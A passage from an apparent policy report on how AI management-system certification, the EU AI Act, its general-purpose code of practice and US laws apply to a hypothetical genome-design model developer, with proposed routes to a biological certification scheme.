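The findings on auditors and customers carry over best, because they concern how people behave when somebody pays or watches them, and do not depend on how often the harm occurs. Researchers could also test them directly for AI by giving several certification bodies the same invented company file, with a serious gap in its misuse assessment, and counting how many notice the gap. This would show whether auditors can spot a developer that has barely considered attacks, but not whether certification prevents them.

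## Legal recognition and proposals for a biological certification scheme

Lawmakers can give a certificate legal weight before anyone has shown that certification reduces harm. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has only a little legal weight so far. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) write in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that it can serve as evidence of due care in a negligence case. If a stranger misused the example developer's genome model and victims sued, the developer could present its certificate in court. The victims' lawyers would probably then ask for the misuse assessment behind it.

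### The presumption of conformity in the EU

The EU's AI Act offers stronger recognition, called the *presumption of conformity*. A company that follows certain European standards counts as meeting the legal requirements that those standards cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities that disagree then have to prove their case. A standard gains this effect in four steps:

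1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it.
2. The standards bodies draft and adopt it, with an annex that matches its clauses to the law.
3. The Commission checks whether it reflects the law accurately.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 outside this procedure. The European foreword mentions no request from the Commission, and the contents list has no annex that maps clauses to the AI Act. The Commission has said that the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. Darapaneni and colleagues expect certification to shorten the work of setting up that system, but a certificate does not create the presumption of conformity.

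The Commission therefore asked for a new standard. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). BSI describes EN 18286 as a way to prepare for the Act's conformity assessment.

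EN 18286 is the only AI Act standard to have got this far. *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the others are still in development. They include the risk management standard, which is the most relevant to misuse. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council cited these delays among their reasons for amending the Act. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

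None of this helps the example developer much. EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, according to its abstract, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include designing genomes. A company that built the model into a medical device might have to comply, but its duties would cover the device, not other people's use of the published weights.

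*Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating AI systems for biological design as high-risk. Developers would have to assess the risks before deployment and document their training data, and sensitive applications would be subject to independent oversight. This would cover the example developer's problem fairly directly, but the proposal is one line in a table of possible reforms and does not define which systems would count.

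### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The EU has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

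A rough calculation shows where the example developer stands. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter for every DNA letter it reads. Suppose that the model has 10 billion parameters and reads 2 trillion letters:

6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²³ operations

The model is just over the computing threshold, but it probably falls outside the rules because it generates DNA, not language. Some doubt remains because, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model's status ultimately depends on its "significant generality", which the Commission's guidelines do not define. They give weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow to count. A genome model is arguably closer to a weather model than to a chatbot, though a version that also answered questions in English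 would be harder to classify.

The Act also excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research. A university group might rely on this exclusion, but it is debatable whether weights that anyone can download still serve research alone.

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, usually those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. This threshold is about 80 times the example developer's total. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these rules. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts submitted in July 2025. The code does not give the presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose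 models.

The code is more specific about biological risk than either ISO standard. Its safety chapter requires every signatory with such a model to assess risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The company must define measurable risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what the model can do, and explain which tiers it considers acceptable. It may not release the model if the risk is unacceptable. The company chooses its own tiers, as it would choose its own criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, but it has to justify them and show them to the EU's AI Office.

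The code also divides up responsibility for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four roles that a company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under ISO/IEC 42001, one founder of the example developer could hold almost all of this authority. Four separate roles would strain a 30-person company, and DG CNECT considers proportionality when interpreting the requirement.

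Under these rules, the code covers a very large chatbot that can also design proteins, but probably not a smaller model trained only on genomes, even if the smaller model is better at designing viruses.

### American law

Colorado came closest to recognising ISO/IEC 42001. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, named the standard among the frameworks companies could use to show sound risk management. The act covered systems that make important decisions about people, and it never took effect. Darapaneni and colleagues recount that Colorado postponed it to June 2026, a court blocked it in April 2026, and the state replaced it in May with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement keeps a disclosure duty but drops the impact assessments, so companies would have much less to prove with a certificate.

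California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk directly by requiring large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The framework must describe how the developer takes international standards into account, but the law does not require a certificate. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold more than 800 times the example developer's total. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also targets the largest frontier developers.

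US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report safety-test results for models trained mainly on biological sequences, if the training took more than 10²³ operations. The threshold for other models was a thousand times higher. The example developer would have had to report, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Federal biosecurity policy has dealt mostly with experiments. The government's May 2024 policy on dual-use research encouraged but did not require institutions to review computational models that could directly help someone design a dangerous agent. A year later, Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace that policy. Such policies work largely through research funding, so a developer with a federal grant should check the grant's current terms.

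| Rule | Biological design models it reaches | The example developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Those built into a listed use or a regulated product | Outside |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | General models that can also design sequences | Probably outside |
| AI Act, systemic risk, and the code's safety chapter | The same, usually above 10²⁵ operations | Outside |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None as such; it concerns decisions about people | Outside |
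| California SB 53 | General models above 10²⁶ operations, from large developers | Outside |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Models trained mainly on biological sequences, above 10²³ operations | Would have had to report |

### Three possible routes to a biological scheme

African institutions have the same gap between biology and AI. Masisi and colleagues find that the Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, bases its certification on physical containment and has no framework for auditing biological design models. The African Union's development agency has a roadmap that provides for a continental AI certification standard, but it lacks guidelines on screening sequences.

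To close the gap, a scheme would need named hazards, competent tests, a limit that the company does not set, a rule that stops a release, and auditors who know biology. It could extend ISO/IEC 42001, widen ISO 35001 or be a separate standard for evaluations. No published proposal appears to take either of the first two routes for biological design models, so the first two columns below are this report's own analysis. The third column builds on an existing standard for AI evaluators, but its biological content is also this report's analysis.

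| What the scheme needs | Extension of ISO/IEC 42001 | Wider ISO 35001 | Standard for evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazards | An annex of biological capabilities | New definitions that cover models | A list of capabilities to test |
| Competent testing | A required report from a qualified evaluator | The same | Its main purpose |
| An outside limit | A reference to a regulator's or expert body's limit | The same | A pass mark, or a reference to one |
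| A release gate | A new operational requirement | A new requirement beside those on transport | A law, contract or management system would have to supply it |
| Biological expertise | An addition to the rules in ISO/IEC 42006 | Probably present, but auditors would need to learn about AI | Evaluators who know both fields |

### Extending ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC have long adapted ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, to particular sectors. ISO/IEC 27019, for example, covers energy utilities. ISO/IEC 27009 sets the rules for such extensions. They may add requirements or make existing ones more specific, but may not weaken those in ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 27701 began in 2019 as an extension for privacy and became a standalone standard in 2025.

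*Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) proposes a comparable extension for AI security in Germany. Germany's information security office publishes a detailed catalogue of security measures that is compatible with ISO/IEC 27001. Pötsch compared this catalogue with what common AI systems need, kept the modules that already fitted, and proposed four new ones on governance, data, models and platforms. A national version of ISO/IEC 42001 would add the AI Act's requirements, and auditors would need a matching qualification.

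The same method could work for biology. The extension could keep the existing controls on data provenance, verification and deployment, and would add tests for particular capabilities, both on the model as trained and after the further training users are likely to attempt. It would also bar the company from publishing the weights until an independent party had confirmed that the scores were within the limit. ISO/IEC 42001 already has an informative annex on using the management system "across domains or sectors", so a sector document would fit the standard's design.

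However, a company could ignore the extension and still hold the ordinary certificate, and most customers would not know to check which one it had. The market would also be small. A certification body with two genome companies as clients would have little reason to employ a virologist, and might hire the same few consultants as its competitors.

### Widening ISO 35001

ISO is already revising ISO 35001, and the working group could use the revision to extend the standard's scope to organisations that develop biological design models. The definition of biorisk would need little change. A separate category for models and sensitive sequence data would be cleaner than expanding the definition of biological material. Including model weights in that definition would be a mistake, because the clauses on decontamination and transport would then apply to computer files.

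The new edition would also need a rule, like the one in CEN's older agreement, that lets organizations exclude requirements that do not apply to them. Otherwise, model developers would need procedures for laboratory waste, and hospital laboratories would need procedures for models they do not develop.

This route would work best for a company with both a laboratory and a model. Its biosafety committee could review a proposed release of weights in the same meeting as a proposed experiment. Masisi and colleagues similarly recommend that existing biosafety and research reviews at African institutions take AI into account, but they do not propose changing ISO 35001. The advantage is smaller for the example developer because it has no biosafety committee.

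Biosafety specialists might reasonably object that the change would burden a standard that relatively few laboratories have adopted. They also have limited time, because the next edition is due by November 2028. If it leaves models out, a further revision could easily take until the 2030s.

### A standard for evaluations

A standard for evaluations would apply to the people who test the model. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group focused on independent AI testing, has published one called AEF-1. Bodkin and colleagues describe it as a voluntary standard and checklist that outside evaluators can use to show they had a baseline level of "independence, access, and transparency". It covers access to the AI system, data and documents, but does not require access to the source code, the development process or the developer's staff.

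AEF-1 could help a funder find out whether the example developer chose a friendly evaluator or withheld the model until the last day. As described here, it would not show whether the evaluator had run the right biological test. An independent team with full access could spend a month checking whether a genome model predicts harmless mutations accurately and learn almost nothing about viral design. A biological version would have to specify which capabilities to test, which methods to use and what qualifications evaluators need. An accreditation body could then assess evaluators much as it assesses other testing laboratories.

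Bodkin and colleagues also describe a four-level assurance scale by Brundage and colleagues, which runs from limited to very high. From the second level up, auditors spend months or longer inside a company, examine its systems and processes, and may interview staff. This is a better way to find out whether a company skipped its own release review, but it demands a lot of a small developer.

None of these documents would stop a release by itself. The audits of staff understanding that Bodkin and colleagues propose suggest a way to do so. A team that fails an audit must stop work on the affected part until it has fixed the problem and the auditors have verified the correction, though it can appeal. Under a similar rule for genome models, a company whose model failed a test could not publish it until the company had retrained the model and an evaluator had repeated the test. The appeal matters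 because a poor test could otherwise block a useful model indefinitely.

### Giving a voluntary scheme some force

Berman argues that voluntary standards for DNA synthesis are unevenly adopted and lack enforcement. In 2024, researchers at MIT showed how easily they could order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Berman proposes binding international rules. Failing those, Berman proposes that large economies require compliance with screening for access to their markets, public contracts and research funding. The article explicitly excludes AI models, so applying its argument to them goes beyond what Berman proposes.

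Research funding would be the easiest of these to use. Many developers of biological design models depend on grants, and a funder can withhold the final payment if a developer publishes a model without testing it. Market access would work less well, because a developer in another country can post free weights online and anyone can download them without going through customs. Public contracts would influence companies that sell to governments, but not groups that give their models away.

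The EU's 2026 amendments contain a possible legal model from a different field. They prohibit AI systems that can foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse.

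Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, a similar rule for genome models would require evidence that leaving out viral data had reduced the dangerous capability. But under the recitals, providers are expected to allow only for circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification". Further training a genome model on viral data is arguably such a modification, so a biological rule would have to cover it, or models with published weights could pass easily. Enforcement would also be harder, because an inspector can recognise a prohibited image but may need a laboratory to tell whether a designed sequence works.

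### Cost, secrecy and speed

Any of these schemes would take up a large share of a small developer's staff time. If preparing for an audit and answering the auditors' questions took six person-months a year, that would be 1.7% of the example developer's working time but 12.5% of a four-person university group's. An evaluation standard would be easier on small groups because it requires work only when a group has a model to release, while a management system requires it every year. A quick screening test could also exempt weak models from the full evaluation. Funders could pay for the remaining evaluations from a central pool, which would also keep developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators.

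A full test report on a genome model might reveal which dangerous designs it handles best, and so help an attacker choose among models. Evaluators could publish only the version tested and whether it passed, and give the details to the funder and a government biosecurity office. If the weights were already public, even a "fail" would be useful to an attacker, which is another reason to test models before releasing their weights. The evaluators' contract would also need to let them warn the authorities, because the ordinary confidentiality rules for certification bodies could prevent this.

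Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the test is any good. People already dispute how openly Europe writes its AI standards. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations that write them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A biological standard could publish its procedures, its limits and the names of the experts who set them, while keeping some test sequences confidential, which would also make it harder for companies to train a model to pass.

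Formal standard-setting is slow compared with model development. The Commission waited about three years and five months from its first request to the first standard it could cite. The experts who wrote the code of practice finished less than a year after the AI Act entered into force, partly because they did not need agreement from dozens of national standards bodies. A biological scheme could therefore use a formal standard for the parts that change slowly, such as the release gate and the evaluators' independence. An expert body could revise the list of capabilities and the limits every year, and a funder could write the first version into a grant without waiting for ISO.
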